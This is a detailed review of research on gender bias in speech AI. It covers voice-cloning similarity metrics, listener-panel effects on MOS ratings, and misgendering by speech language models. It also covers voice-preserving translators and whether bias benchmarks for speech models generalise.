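Equal correlations mean that the score tracks listeners' judgements as well for women as for men, but it could still be consistently too high for one sex. Suppose a network gave every clone of a woman 0.05 more than an equally convincing clone of a man. The correlation within each sex would stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, but women would appear to have better clones in a table like the one above. A direct test would compare the average scores of male and female pairs that listeners found equally convincing. Tang and Groh have published the individual judgements and the speakers' gender, so anyone can run this test, or check whether listeners rejected clones of women more often than clones of men.

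Similarity scores generally overstate how much a clone sounds like the original speaker. For all 11 models, listeners accepted synthetic voices with high similarity scores less often than expected from real recordings. The clones and morphs in the main test all came from one company's system, so the size of the effect may differ for other systems.

### How the listening panel affects the score

MOS ratings depend partly on who is listening. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed BVCC, a collection of speech samples from past synthesis and voice-conversion systems. About eight people rated each clip from 1 to 5, and the data include the gender of each listener and speaker.

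| Listeners | Average for men's voices | Average for women's voices |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.925 | 3.065 |
| Women | 2.822 | 2.964 |

Men gave scores about 0.10 points higher than women did, whether the speaker was male or female. The difference shrank as the clips' average rating rose, from 0.167 points for clips rated between 1 and 2, to 0.124 between 2 and 3, 0.097 between 3 and 4, and 0.030 above 4.

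The effect of a panel's make-up follows from simple arithmetic:

panel score = W + p × g

W is the average score from female listeners, p is the share of men on the panel, and g is the gap between male and female listeners at that level of quality. If one panel rates clones of both male and female voices and the clones are about equally good, p × g adds the same amount to the scores for each sex and cancels out in the comparison. A panel of eight men would then report the same gap between male and female voices as a panel of eight women.

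The term doesn't cancel if different people rate the two sets of clones. This can easily happen when each clip goes to a handful of listeners. Suppose six men and two women rate the women's clones, and two men and six women rate the men's. The share of men differs by half, so the women's clones gain half of g:

| Average rating of the clips | Male minus female listeners | Spurious lead for women's clones |
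|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| 2–3 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| 3–4 | 0.097 | 0.049 |
| 4–5 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

Swapping the panels would give men's clones the same spurious lead.

The term also fails to cancel when a system clones one sex much worse than the other. Suppose its clones of men were excellent and its clones of women poor. Male raters score poor speech 0.167 points higher than female raters do, but excellent speech only 0.030 points higher, so a panel of men would report a gap 0.137 points smaller than a panel of women would. If the clones of men and women were in neighbouring quality bands, the two panels' gaps would differ by 0.03 to 0.07 points.

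These shifts are small, but so are the gaps that cloning studies report. If studies published the panel's gender balance for each set of voices, readers could check for these shifts.

The finding comes from a single collection, because no other collection that Ren and colleagues could use records the gender of both speaker and listener. Their significance tests also treat some 39,000 ratings as independent, though the same people presumably rated many clips each, so a few men who rated generously could account for more of the difference than the tests indicate.

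Ren and colleagues trained a standard automatic MOS model on such ratings, averaged for each clip, without any gender information, and compared its predictions with the ratings of each sex. The mean squared error was 0.372 against men's ratings and 0.430 against women's, even though clips had more female than male raters on average. They conclude that the averaged ratings favour male standards, but the gap may also reflect the greater variation in women's ratings, since more variable scores are harder to predict. The model ranked clips almost equally well for men and women (correlations of 0.806 and 0.802). Giving it separate outputs for male and female listeners reduced the errors to 0.332 for men and 0.366 for women.

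The speaker's gender matters more for the cloning results. In BVCC, male and female listeners both rated women's voices about 0.14 points higher, perhaps because the better systems happened to use them. A model trained on such ratings would presumably learn to score women's voices higher, which could explain some of their 0.07-point lead in *RVCBench*. The human ratings in *RVCBench* can't be used to check this lead, because its small listening test averaged 4.67 out of 5, too close to the top of the scale to separate good models from one another.

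### Cloned queer and transgender voices

The "women" and "men" in these benchmarks are almost certainly mostly cisgender, meaning that their gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested whether cloning works as well for "gender-expansive" speakers, their term for people who say they are not cisgender. They compared 14 such speakers from the MAGES collection with 14 Americans, seven labelled male and seven female, from GLOBE, a general collection. They assume that most of the GLOBE speakers are cisgender, but GLOBE doesn't record this, and a classifier supplied some of its gender labels.

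Six systems cloned each speaker's voice from about ten seconds of audio and read 15 sentences in it. Sixteen listeners compared clones of eight speakers, four from each group, with the real voices and rated the similarity from 0 to 100. Three speaker-recognition networks scored the similarity for all 28 speakers. The last three columns of the table show which group's clones each network scored as significantly closer to the original voices.

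| System | Listeners: gender-expansive | Listeners: cisgender | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet | ReDimNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | Gender-expansive | No difference | Gender-expansive |
| E2 TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | Gender-expansive | Gender-expansive | Gender-expansive |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | Gender-expansive | No difference | Gender-expansive |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | Gender-expansive | Cisgender | No difference |
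| XTTS | 42.9 | 55.0 | No difference | No difference | Gender-expansive |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | Cisgender | Cisgender | Cisgender |

Listeners found clones of gender-expansive speakers closer to the original in three systems and less close in two, with no significant difference in Zonos. The decreases were 12 and 19 points, and the increases were about 7. Francis and colleagues suggest that training data may be the reason. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and E2 TTS were trained on spontaneous speech, which probably includes a wider range of voices.

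XTTS is the clearest case of a failure that doesn't show up in the standard scores. Listeners rated its clones of gender-expansive speakers 12 points lower, but two networks scored the groups the same and the third scored the gender-expansive clones slightly higher. All three networks detected the larger failure in LinaSpeech.

The other two usual scores also failed to reveal the XTTS problem. The word error rate differed significantly only for LinaSpeech, at 14.1% for gender-expansive speakers and 7.2% for the others. UTMOS naturalness scores were 0.04 to 0.10 points higher for the cisgender clones in all six systems, whereas another MOS predictor showed no difference in four systems and gave the gender-expansive clones higher scores in the other two. At least one predictor must be wrong, but the listeners rated only similarity, so their ratings can't show which. The consistent difference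 in UTMOS scores also supports the suspicion that its higher scores for women's clones in *RVCBench* reflect the voices themselves more than how well the models copied them.

Francis and colleagues think that the automatic tools fail because their training data contain too few queer and transgender voices. The scores can also miss changes to a voice, because neither MOS nor word error rate measures whether a fluent, easily understood clone has lost what made the speaker recognisable. The paper cites earlier work in which queer listeners judged that speech synthesis had made gay men's voices sound less gay. Speaker-recognition networks should in principle detect such changes, but they are trained to tell speakers apart, and the features most useful for that may not be the ones that matter to listeners.

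Some of the disagreement may come from the study design. The networks scored clones of 28 speakers and the listeners only eight, so the two results partly concern different people. The listening test had four speakers per group, so one unusual voice could shift a group's average considerably. The recordings also came from two collections, which may differ in sound quality. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the results, since it would have to help gender-expansive speakers in some systems and hurt them in others.

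A larger study would need more recordings, but Francis and colleagues found only two speech collections that explicitly include queer speakers, and only one had enough voices for their test. They are wary of simply building a big public collection, because a labelled set of queer and transgender voices could expose the speakers to abuse. They recommend strict rules on consent and access, and want the communities concerned to help create any such collection.

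## Does a speech-to-speech model follow the voice or the topic?

A cloning system reads out the text it receives and doesn't need to make any judgement about the speaker. A speech LLM that summarises or translates a recording receives both the words and the voice, which can suggest different genders, as when a man talks about nurseries. Liu and colleagues built their experiment around such conflicts.

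### Separating the voice from the topic

The researchers needed passages on stereotyped topics, worded to give no clue to the speaker's gender. They took occupations and activities with a known gender imbalance from existing bias tests and had a language model write first-person passages about them. The passages contain no gendered pronouns or nouns, and the Spanish ones also avoid adjectives like "cansado" or "cansada" ("tired"), whose endings depend on the speaker's gender. A panel of language models rated how strongly each passage fitted a stereotype. The researchers kept the ten strongest per category, and a volunteer with near-native command of all three languages checked them.

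The 90 passages cover masculine, neutral and feminine topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin, with ten passages per topic type in each language. Each is fairly short, about 65 words in English. For each language, one male and one female text-to-speech voice from Microsoft's Azure service read every passage, which made 180 recordings in which the speaker's gender and the topic vary independently.

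The researchers chose the three languages because they mark gender to different degrees in speech. They preferred Spanish to French, whose gendered endings are often silent.

Two of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Live, are available only through their makers' services. The other three, Zhipu's GLM-4-Voice, Moonshot's Kimi-Audio and StepFun's Step-Audio-2-mini, are open, so anyone can download them. Each model performed five tasks.

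| Task | Instruction | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | Repeat the passage word for word | Whether the topic changes the sound of the output voice |
| Paraphrase | Reword the passage, keeping "I" | The same, and whether gendered words appear unprompted |
| Translate | Translate Spanish or Mandarin into English | The same, across languages |
| Summarise | Describe the content in one sentence, using "he" or "she" | Which pronoun the model chooses |
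| Describe | Say one word, "male" or "female" | The model's judgement of the speaker |

### Checking the input voices

Modern TTS adapts its delivery to the text. If Azure's male voice read the nursery passage in a softer, higher tone, a model that answered "female" might be responding to the sound rather than the topic.

The researchers' two gender classifiers agreed with the intended gender of every recording, but that only rules out drastic changes. So they also tested in each of the three languages whether gender-related measures varied with the topic within a single voice. These measures were pitch, the scores of both classifiers and a combined femininity index.

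One of these 12 tests found a significant difference, in one classifier's scores for the Spanish voices (p = 0.018). The difference is too small to matter, because the averages differed by at most 0.007 points, while the male and female voices were about 13 points apart on the same scale. The neutral passages, not the masculine ones, had the lowest scores. One significant result in 12 tests could also easily occur by chance. The models' reactions to the topic must therefore come from the words.

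### A test that three models could not fail

Liu and colleagues tested whether the topic affected the output voice by subtracting each input's femininity index from its output's. The index averages pitch, formants and the two classifiers' scores on a common scale. They compared the change in the index for mismatched recordings (a man's voice on a feminine topic or a woman's on a masculine one) with the change for the same voice on neutral topics.

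The difference was indistinguishable from zero (−0.018 ± 0.020). When the models repeated passages word for word, the effect of the topic did not depend on the speaker's voice in any of the 15 combinations of model and language.

However, all five models answer in a fixed voice. The three open ones use one built-in voice for every answer, so a stereotype could not have changed the voice's sex. Liu and colleagues point out that such a model passes the test because of its design, so passing is not evidence of fairness.

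GPT-4o-audio and Gemini generate their voices more freely. The researchers used one preset for each throughout, but some drift was possible. They found significant shifts in 4 of 44 comparisons for these two models, and chance would produce about two. Three went towards the stereotype and one away from it, and none reappeared in another task or language.

This is better evidence than the pooled figure, which includes three models that could hardly drift. If all five models contribute equally, a drift of 0.05 in the two closed models would change the pooled figure by only 0.02, about the size of the reported uncertainty. A small drift in GPT-4o-audio or Gemini is still possible.

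### "Male" or "female" in one word

In the describe task, the model was instructed to listen to the voice and report whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman, so the topic should have made no difference.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the topic as an odds ratio, where 1 would mean no effect. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. GPT-4o-audio misgendered 29% of speakers on neutral topics, so its odds of misgendering were 0.29 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.41. Its odds ratio was 22 per step, where one step is from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine. Moving the topic one step away from the speaker's gender raises the odds to 0.41 × 22, or about 9, which is a probability of 90%. Moving it one step toward the speaker's gender divides the odds by 22 and gives a probability of 2%. The researchers observed these rates for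 mismatched and matched recordings, respectively.

The table gives the share of speakers that each model misgendered. The matched and neutral figures cover all three languages.

| Model | Matched | Neutral | Mismatched, English | Mismatched, Spanish | Mismatched, Mandarin | Odds ratio per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% | 24.3 |
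| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.4 |

All five odds ratios are above 1 and statistically significant, so the topic pulled every model towards the stereotype. But three models still followed the voice more often than the topic. Averaged over the three languages, Gemini misgendered 42% of mismatched speakers, Step-Audio-2-mini 30% and Kimi-Audio 18%. The researchers' conclusion that every model judges by the content and not by the voice therefore fits GPT-4o-audio but not these three.

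The odds ratio also ranks the models differently from the error rate, which a user would care more about. Gemini has the highest ratio but makes fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4o-audio on mismatched recordings. Its misgendering rate on neutral topics was only 3%, and multiplying those odds by 24 gives a rate of about 43%, close to what the researchers observed.

Liu and colleagues take the low error rates on matched recordings as evidence that the models could tell the voices apart and that the topic overrode this information. But a model that ignored the voice and answered from the topic would also get them all right. The neutral topics are a better check because each passage exists in both voices, so a model that ignored the voice would be wrong exactly half the time. Gemini was wrong 3% of the time, so it could clearly tell the voices apart, and its errors on mismatched recordings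 are good evidence that the topic overrode the voice. GPT-4o-audio made some use of the voice on neutral topics and almost none on stereotyped ones. GLM-4-Voice was wrong 48% of the time on neutral topics, close to guessing, so its low odds ratio probably doesn't mean it resists stereotypes.

The experiment's main criterion is that a model's answer stay the same when only the topic changes. Unlike most of the tests that use speakers' voices, it doesn't require that a voice reveal a person's gender. A model that fails it is unreliable for transgender and non-binary speakers as well.

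### Pronouns in the summaries

The summaries are a second measure of the same bias, and 92% of them contained a gendered pronoun. Half the recordings on each topic were in a woman's voice, so a model that followed the voice would have used "she" in about half of its summaries, whatever the topic. The last two columns show how much the use of "she" rose from masculine to feminine topics, in percentage points.

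| Model | "She", masculine topics | "She", neutral topics | "She", feminine topics | Rise for the male voices | Rise for the female voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 8% | 22% | 52% | 37 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 51% | 80% | 100% | 81 | 17 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 32% | 45% | 19 | −1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 76% | 88% | 85% | 18 | 0 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 26% | 58% | 86% | 76 | 44 |

The topic again shifted all five models in the stereotypical direction, though only weakly for GLM-4-Voice and Kimi-Audio. The models' defaults differed much more than those of translation systems, which nearly all favour masculine forms. GPT-4o-audio leaned towards "he", while Gemini and Kimi-Audio leaned towards "she".

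Kimi-Audio's English results are the oddest. It made no errors on mismatched recordings when asked for the speaker's gender, yet its summaries defaulted to "she", so it could evidently use the voice but didn't when choosing a pronoun. The speech LLM Qwen2-Audio showed a similar gap, in that its internal vectors contained the speaker's gender but its answers didn't reflect it.

These rates don't show how often the models would assign a gender without being told to, because the instruction required "he" or "she". Only 5% of the paraphrases, which had no such requirement, contained a gendered third-person pronoun. All of those were in Mandarin, and most used the masculine written form of "tā".

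The translations contained no gendered pronouns. This is little evidence for or against bias in translation, because the task kept the first person and the target language was always English. Translating from English into Spanish would have required a choice between "cansado" and "cansada" (the masculine and feminine forms of "tired"). The Spanish paraphrases could also have shown such choices, but the published count covers only third-person pronouns.

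### How far the result replicates

Liu and colleagues found no language in which a model's judgements moved significantly against the stereotype. The size of the effect varies a great deal, but much of that variation is based on small samples. Each model had about 20 mismatched recordings per language, so Step-Audio-2-mini's error rates of 50% in English and 20% in Spanish represent about ten errors and four, a difference that could be due to chance.

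Kimi-Audio's difference between languages is too large for that. It made no errors on mismatched recordings in English or Spanish but misgendered 55% of mismatched speakers in Mandarin, where its pronouns also followed the topic. Either the model handles Mandarin differently or it had trouble with these two Mandarin voices. The design can't distinguish these explanations because each language has its own pair of voices. The results on neutral topics are consistent with the second explanation. If Kimi-Audio also made no errors on neutral topics in English and Spanish, all its neutral-topic errors were in Mandarin, and it got about half of those Mandarin recordings wrong, as expected from guessing.

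The researchers acknowledge that a language model wrote the passages and that only one person checked them. A tested model may share associations with the model that wrote the passages, which would strengthen the effect. Choosing the most stereotyped passages probably strengthens it as well, so GPT-4o-audio's 90% is not an estimate of how often it would misgender people in ordinary conversation.

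The two commercial models also have successors. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May, and OpenAI's *Realtime translation* now recommends version 2.1 for voice assistants. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes Gemini 3.8 Live. The experiment found the bias in five models of different makes, but no published study seems to have repeated it on the newer models, so it is unclear whether the bias persists in current products.

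### Translators that copy the speaker's voice

A drift test is more informative for a translator that copies the speaker's voice, because its output can change gender. Liu and colleagues suggest voice-preserving models as one safeguard but tested none. Such a model might still choose the wrong pronoun.

Hibiki, from the French laboratory Kyutai, translates French speech into English while the speaker is still talking. Few recordings exist of one person saying the same thing in two languages, so Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, made synthetic ones. They translated the transcripts of French recordings and used a text-to-speech system to generate the English in a voice copied from ten seconds of the original.

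Some of these copies were poor. Keeping only the pairs with a speaker similarity above 0.40 would have meant discarding about 45% of the data. Instead, the researchers labelled each pair with one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good", and trained Hibiki with the labels. In use, Hibiki computes its scores for the next piece of sound under both extreme labels and combines them:

combined score = γ × score("very good") + (1 − γ) × score("very bad")

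With γ above 1, the output moves further from what a poor copy would sound like. At γ = 3, speaker similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.52, with almost no loss of translation quality. At γ = 10, translation quality fell because some of the speech became unintelligible, and still higher values produced an exaggerated French accent. The researchers attribute the accent to the network that graded the copies, whose similarity scores apparently depend partly on accent.

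The successor, Hibiki-Zero, translates from four languages into English. In *Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data*, Labiausse, Fabre and colleagues (2026) compared it with Meta's Seamless on short recordings and also asked listeners to rate the resemblance from 0 to 100.

| Source language | Seamless, similarity score | Hibiki-Zero, similarity score | Seamless, listeners | Hibiki-Zero, listeners |
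|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.19 | 0.50 | 21 | 70 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.57 | 21 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 0.24 | 0.51 | 33 | 61 |
| German | 0.21 | 0.52 | 25 | 65 |

The original Hibiki scored 0.36 on the French recordings, and listeners rated it 45. *X-Dubbing* (2026), using a similar network, reports the same score for Hibiki on French TED talks.

*STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested several other systems on translation between Chinese and English. Average voice similarity was 0.30 into English and 0.25 into Chinese for SeamlessExpressive, 0.42 and 0.35 for the commercial interpreter Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, and 0.50 and 0.43 for a cascade with a cloning TTS system, which did best. The full Step-Audio 2 model scored 0.48 and 0.33, which would be surprising if it always spoke in one voice. The fixed voice that Liu and colleagues found in the smaller version may therefore depend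 on the model's configuration.

None of these studies reports whether the output voice has the same perceived gender as the speaker. A low similarity score might mean that a woman's voice has become a man's, or only that it sounds like another woman. The studies also don't break down their average similarity scores by the speaker's gender. Cheng and colleagues considered speakers' gender when choosing recordings, so they presumably have the labels to do this.

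Broader benchmarks have the same gap. Koudounas and colleagues use 46 metrics, which include speaker similarity but not perceived gender. They also recommend a smaller set of ten metrics for each direction of translation. The set for translating out of English replaces speaker similarity with a metric that compares how the energy of the sound rises and falls, so a tester who used only that set could easily miss a change in the voice's gender.

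Listeners' ratings of similarity don't answer the question either. The rating instructions in *Seamless* mention perceived gender as one part of a voice's overall impression. One of their examples suggests a rating of 2 or 3 out of 5 for two young voices, one breathy and high-pitched and the other nasal and low-pitched. So a translation that made a young woman sound like a young man could get a middling score.

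Commercial live translators now also copy aspects of the speaker's voice. According to OpenAI's *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate*, developers can't choose a preset voice for that model because its output follows the speaker's general tone, pitch and style. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes translation that preserves intonation, pacing and pitch. Both are product descriptions and include no measurements of perceived gender.

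The clearest evidence that the gender can change is in Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, which lists among the known limitations of Live Translate that voices may "change gender", shift after long pauses or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. If the voice gets stuck, a man who speaks after a woman might come out in her voice. The card gives no frequencies and doesn't indicate whether men's or women's voices change more often. The web version that Google DeepMind (2026) published on 26 August lists the shifts and the stuck voices but not the change of gender. A post in *Gpt-realtime-translate bugs & feedback*, on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a translator voice that seems to switch at random, but this is a single report and doesn't mention gender.

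Researchers could test this directly by running the Spanish and Mandarin recordings made by Liu and colleagues through these translators. They could then label the output voices with the same two classifiers and count how often the gender changes. Comparing the three kinds of topic would show whether the changes follow the stereotype or occur at random.

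## Do tests of speech language models agree with one another?

Liu and colleagues varied the topic and found that it could override the voice. Other researchers keep the words the same, change only the voice, and check whether a speech LLM answers differently. Many of these tests are multiple choice, because the answers are easy to count. Developers who rely on such a test assume that a model's score predicts its behaviour on other tests and in conversation. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) tested that assumption.

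### Training on one test and measuring on another

The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. In Spoken StereoSet, from 2024, the model hears a sentence and picks a continuation. If a woman says "I walked into my kitchen", the stereotyped choice is putting dinner on the table, the anti-stereotyped one is drinking a beer by the fridge, and a third is irrelevant. In SAGE, which the researchers built themselves, the model hears someone say "I am going to be late", reads that this was a call between a nurse and a doctor, and then chooses who was late: the nurse, the doctor or "can't be determined". If the voice is a man's, "doctor" counts as stereotyped. Each SAGE scenario comes in the same 20 synthetic voices.

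The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) three models: Qwen2-Audio, LTU-AS and LLaMA-Omni. They trained some copies to always pick the stereotyped answer, others the anti-stereotyped one, and others the neutral option in SAGE. The training changed only a small set of weights added to the language model, so the speech encoder kept whatever it had already learned about gender.

Copies of Qwen2-Audio trained on Spoken StereoSet gave the kind of answer they were trained to give on at least 98% of new questions from that test. The table shows the share of anti-stereotyped answers on the other test before and after anti-stereotyped training. A rise means that the training carried over.

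| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Women's voices | Men's voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | SAGE | Spoken StereoSet | 43% → 41% | 50% → 59% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Spoken StereoSet | SAGE | 23% → 25% | 27% → 53% |
| LLaMA-Omni | SAGE | Spoken StereoSet | 37% → 51% | 41% → 52% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Spoken StereoSet | SAGE | 17% → 30% | 28% → 35% |
| LTU-AS | SAGE | Spoken StereoSet | 24% → 25% | 21% → 23% |
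| LTU-AS | Spoken StereoSet | SAGE | 37% → 30% | 47% → 28% |

In Qwen2-Audio, the training carried over for men's voices but hardly at all for women's. In LTU-AS, it had no effect in one direction and the opposite of the intended effect in the other. LLaMA-Omni's apparent success is doubtful because even the copy trained to give *stereotyped* answers on SAGE gave more anti-stereotyped answers on Spoken StereoSet, up from 37% to 49% for women's voices and from 41% to 59% for men's. Before training, LLaMA-Omni often picked none of the three options, so any training may simply have taught it to pick one. The copy trained to be neutral, however, answered "None of the above", which wasn't on the list, more than 70% of the time.

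The SAGE figures are based on 60 questions per sex, so a change of a few points means little, but the 26-point rise for men's voices in Qwen2-Audio is much larger.

The researchers also gave the models four tasks with long answers: comforting someone who cries after work, suggesting a job, deciding on a promotion and writing a bedtime story. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the speaker's gender. After anti-stereotyped training, some scores changed as intended, such as how strongly the answer endorsed the speaker as a leader. Others changed in the opposite direction, and the models still sometimes recommended that women become nurses. With ten women's and ten men's voices per task, the tests could detect only large effects.

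This is good evidence that passing one multiple-choice test isn't enough to show that training has made a model less biased in general. It is weaker evidence about models without that training, since a habit learned from at most a few thousand questions may be shallower than one learned from the original training data. But those models' scores don't agree well across tests either. LLaMA-Omni gave far fewer stereotyped answers than Qwen2-Audio on Spoken StereoSet (35% against 53% for women's voices) and slightly more on SAGE (70% against 68%).

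### The order of the answers

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that language models favour or avoid certain positions in a list. In *When Voice Matters* (2025), Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely tested Qwen2-Audio for this with 732 questions from Spoken StereoSet. With a plain instruction, the model avoided the first option regardless of its content. The pattern was stronger for women's voices. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant at all five settings of the model's randomness but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

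The order effect was not as strong on a second test, an early 60-question version of SAGE. On that test, when the prompt told the model to go against stereotypes and gave an example, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.60 to 0.43 for men's voices but rose from 0.77 to 0.83 for women's. This result comes from 30 questions per sex in two voices each, and the researchers call it preliminary.

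*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests the order effect more broadly. One male and one female synthetic voice read 400 general-knowledge questions to nine models in English, Chinese and Korean, with the answer options in the original or reverse order. Most models did better with the original order. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.5 to 6.75 percentage points lower with the reverse order.

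In the published accuracy figures, reversing the order hurt accuracy more with the woman's voice in 30 of 53 comparisons and more with the man's voice in 22, with one tie. Chance would often produce a split like that. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the earlier finding, with a larger effect for the woman's voice in six of its seven comparisons. These questions have correct answers and Spoken StereoSet's don't, so the test isn't an exact repeat. Still, sensitivity to order has replicated across models, while the extra sensitivity for women's voices has so far appeared mainly in Qwen2-Audio.

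### A masculine default that ignores the voice

Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, object that Spoken StereoSet doesn't consistently put the same question in both a man's and a woman's voice, so apparent differences between male and female voices may come from differences between the sentences. Their dataset has 1,151 questions, each read by four male and four female synthetic voices, for a total of 9,208 recordings. The questions contain no gender cue, and the answer options appear as text.

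Of these questions, 449 offer one stereotypically masculine option and one stereotypically feminine option. The score is the share of masculine choices for men's voices minus the share of feminine choices for women's voices, so zero means no lean toward either option. The smallest model scored 0.62, which means it chose the masculine option about 81% of the time, averaged across men's and women's voices. All six models belong to the LLaMA-Omni series. An asterisk marks a statistically significant lean.

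| Model | Ordinary voices | Gender-neutral voices | With "Cannot be determined" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 1, 8B | 0.38* | 0.37* | −0.32* |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, 0.5B | 0.62* | 0.64* | 0.21* |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, 1.5B | 0.24* | 0.25* | 0.24* |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, 3B | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, 7B | 0.22* | 0.20* | 0.09 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2, 14B | 0.17* | 0.16* | 0.03 |

Five of the six models leaned masculine, although Choi and colleagues write in the paper's text that all six did. To test whether the voices were responsible, they converted the voices to sound gender-neutral, and the scores barely changed.

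This is less surprising because the models hardly used the speaker's voice. Their answers to men's and women's voices overlapped by 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means identical, about as much as on questions about restaurants and films. The overlap was also high on questions where the speaker's sex matters, such as those about biology or sports rules. The models therefore show the masculine default familiar from translation, whoever is speaking.

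The results also depend on the answer format. When the models could answer "Cannot be determined", only two of the six still leaned significantly masculine, and one leaned feminine.

Choi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from Whisper, the speech encoder all six models share, because the underlying text models leaned in various directions when given the same questions as text. That explanation fits the results, but the six models come from one series and share a basic design, so something else they have in common, such as how they were trained to handle speech, could be the cause.

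### Voice input compared with text

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, found models that do react to the voice. They collected 1,370 recordings, mostly of real British and American speakers, and matched each man's recording with one of similar length in which a woman of similar age said the same words in the same accent. Eight models then chose which of two terms better described the speaker, using 12 pairs of jobs, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" or "emotional".

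Bias here means that the choice shifts with the speaker's sex in the stereotyped direction. The measure is a log odds ratio, the logarithm of

(masculine terms for men × feminine terms for women) ÷ (masculine terms for women × feminine terms for men)

and it is zero when the voice makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value, 0.63 for jobs. If a model with that value gave the feminine job to half of the men, it would give it to about 65% of the women.

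LLaMA-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant effect. LLaMA-Omni and Voxtral also identified the speaker's gender correctly only 36% and 53.5% of the time, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that models discriminate more as they get better at recognizing a speaker's gender. They left GPT-4o Audio out of that comparison because it refused to state the speaker's gender, although it had answered the same kind of question for Liu and colleagues.

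For four models they also replaced the recording with its text and a typical name, as in "Mary says:" followed by the words.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, text with name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

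Voice produced stronger stereotypes than first names did in three of the four models, so the claim that voice amplifies bias holds for Gemini and Qwen2-Audio. It fails for GPT-4o Audio, the only OpenAI model tested, where first names produced much stronger stereotypes about jobs and the difference for adjectives was not significant. The test compared voice only with first names, which are a fairly weak hint of gender in a sentence about something else. A stronger written cue, such as "a woman says", might narrow the gap.

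The researchers then lowered the highest-pitched voices, step by step, to the level of the lowest. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of feminine adjectives for these voices fell from about 61% to 47%, the same as for naturally low voices. The researchers conclude that pitch drives the bias. But their software shifted all the frequencies in the recording, which must include the formants, and these mattered more than pitch in the TED-trained translation systems. The experiment shows that the sound of the voice causes the bias, but it doesn't separate the effect of pitch from that of formants.

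### Gender combined with accent

Holtermann and colleagues matched their speakers on accent, so their result is about gender alone. *The Voice Behind the Words* studied gender and accent in combination. It used 12 cloned voices, one man's and one woman's for each of six English accents, and put the same 40 questions to three models in every voice, with and without hesitations, for a total of 2,880 interactions. Another language model, which saw only the text, rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a lower rating for helpfulness counted as bias.

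Accent alone had no significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.33). The woman with an Eastern European accent had the lowest average, 3.15, and the woman with a southern British accent had the highest, 3.62. The man with an Eastern European accent scored 0.38 points higher than the woman with that accent, while the women scored higher than the men for the American and southern British accents. A study with only American and British voices would have found a small advantage for women.

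Each combination of accent and sex had just one voice, however, so the "Eastern European women" are one cloned speaker. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of accent and gender from those of that person's voice or flaws in the cloning. They also had 18 people pick the most and least helpful answers, and these people judged the answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly worse than those to the American one. This supports an accent effect, but the researchers compared only accents, so they didn't test the combination of accent and gender.

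Of the 879 poor answers, 568 came from OmniVinci, 307 from LFM2-Audio and four from Qwen3-Omni. LFM2-Audio had the widest gap between accents, but it also transcribed speech badly and guessed speakers' gender no better than chance. Its weak answers to accented speech probably come more from poor comprehension than from a stereotype about women.

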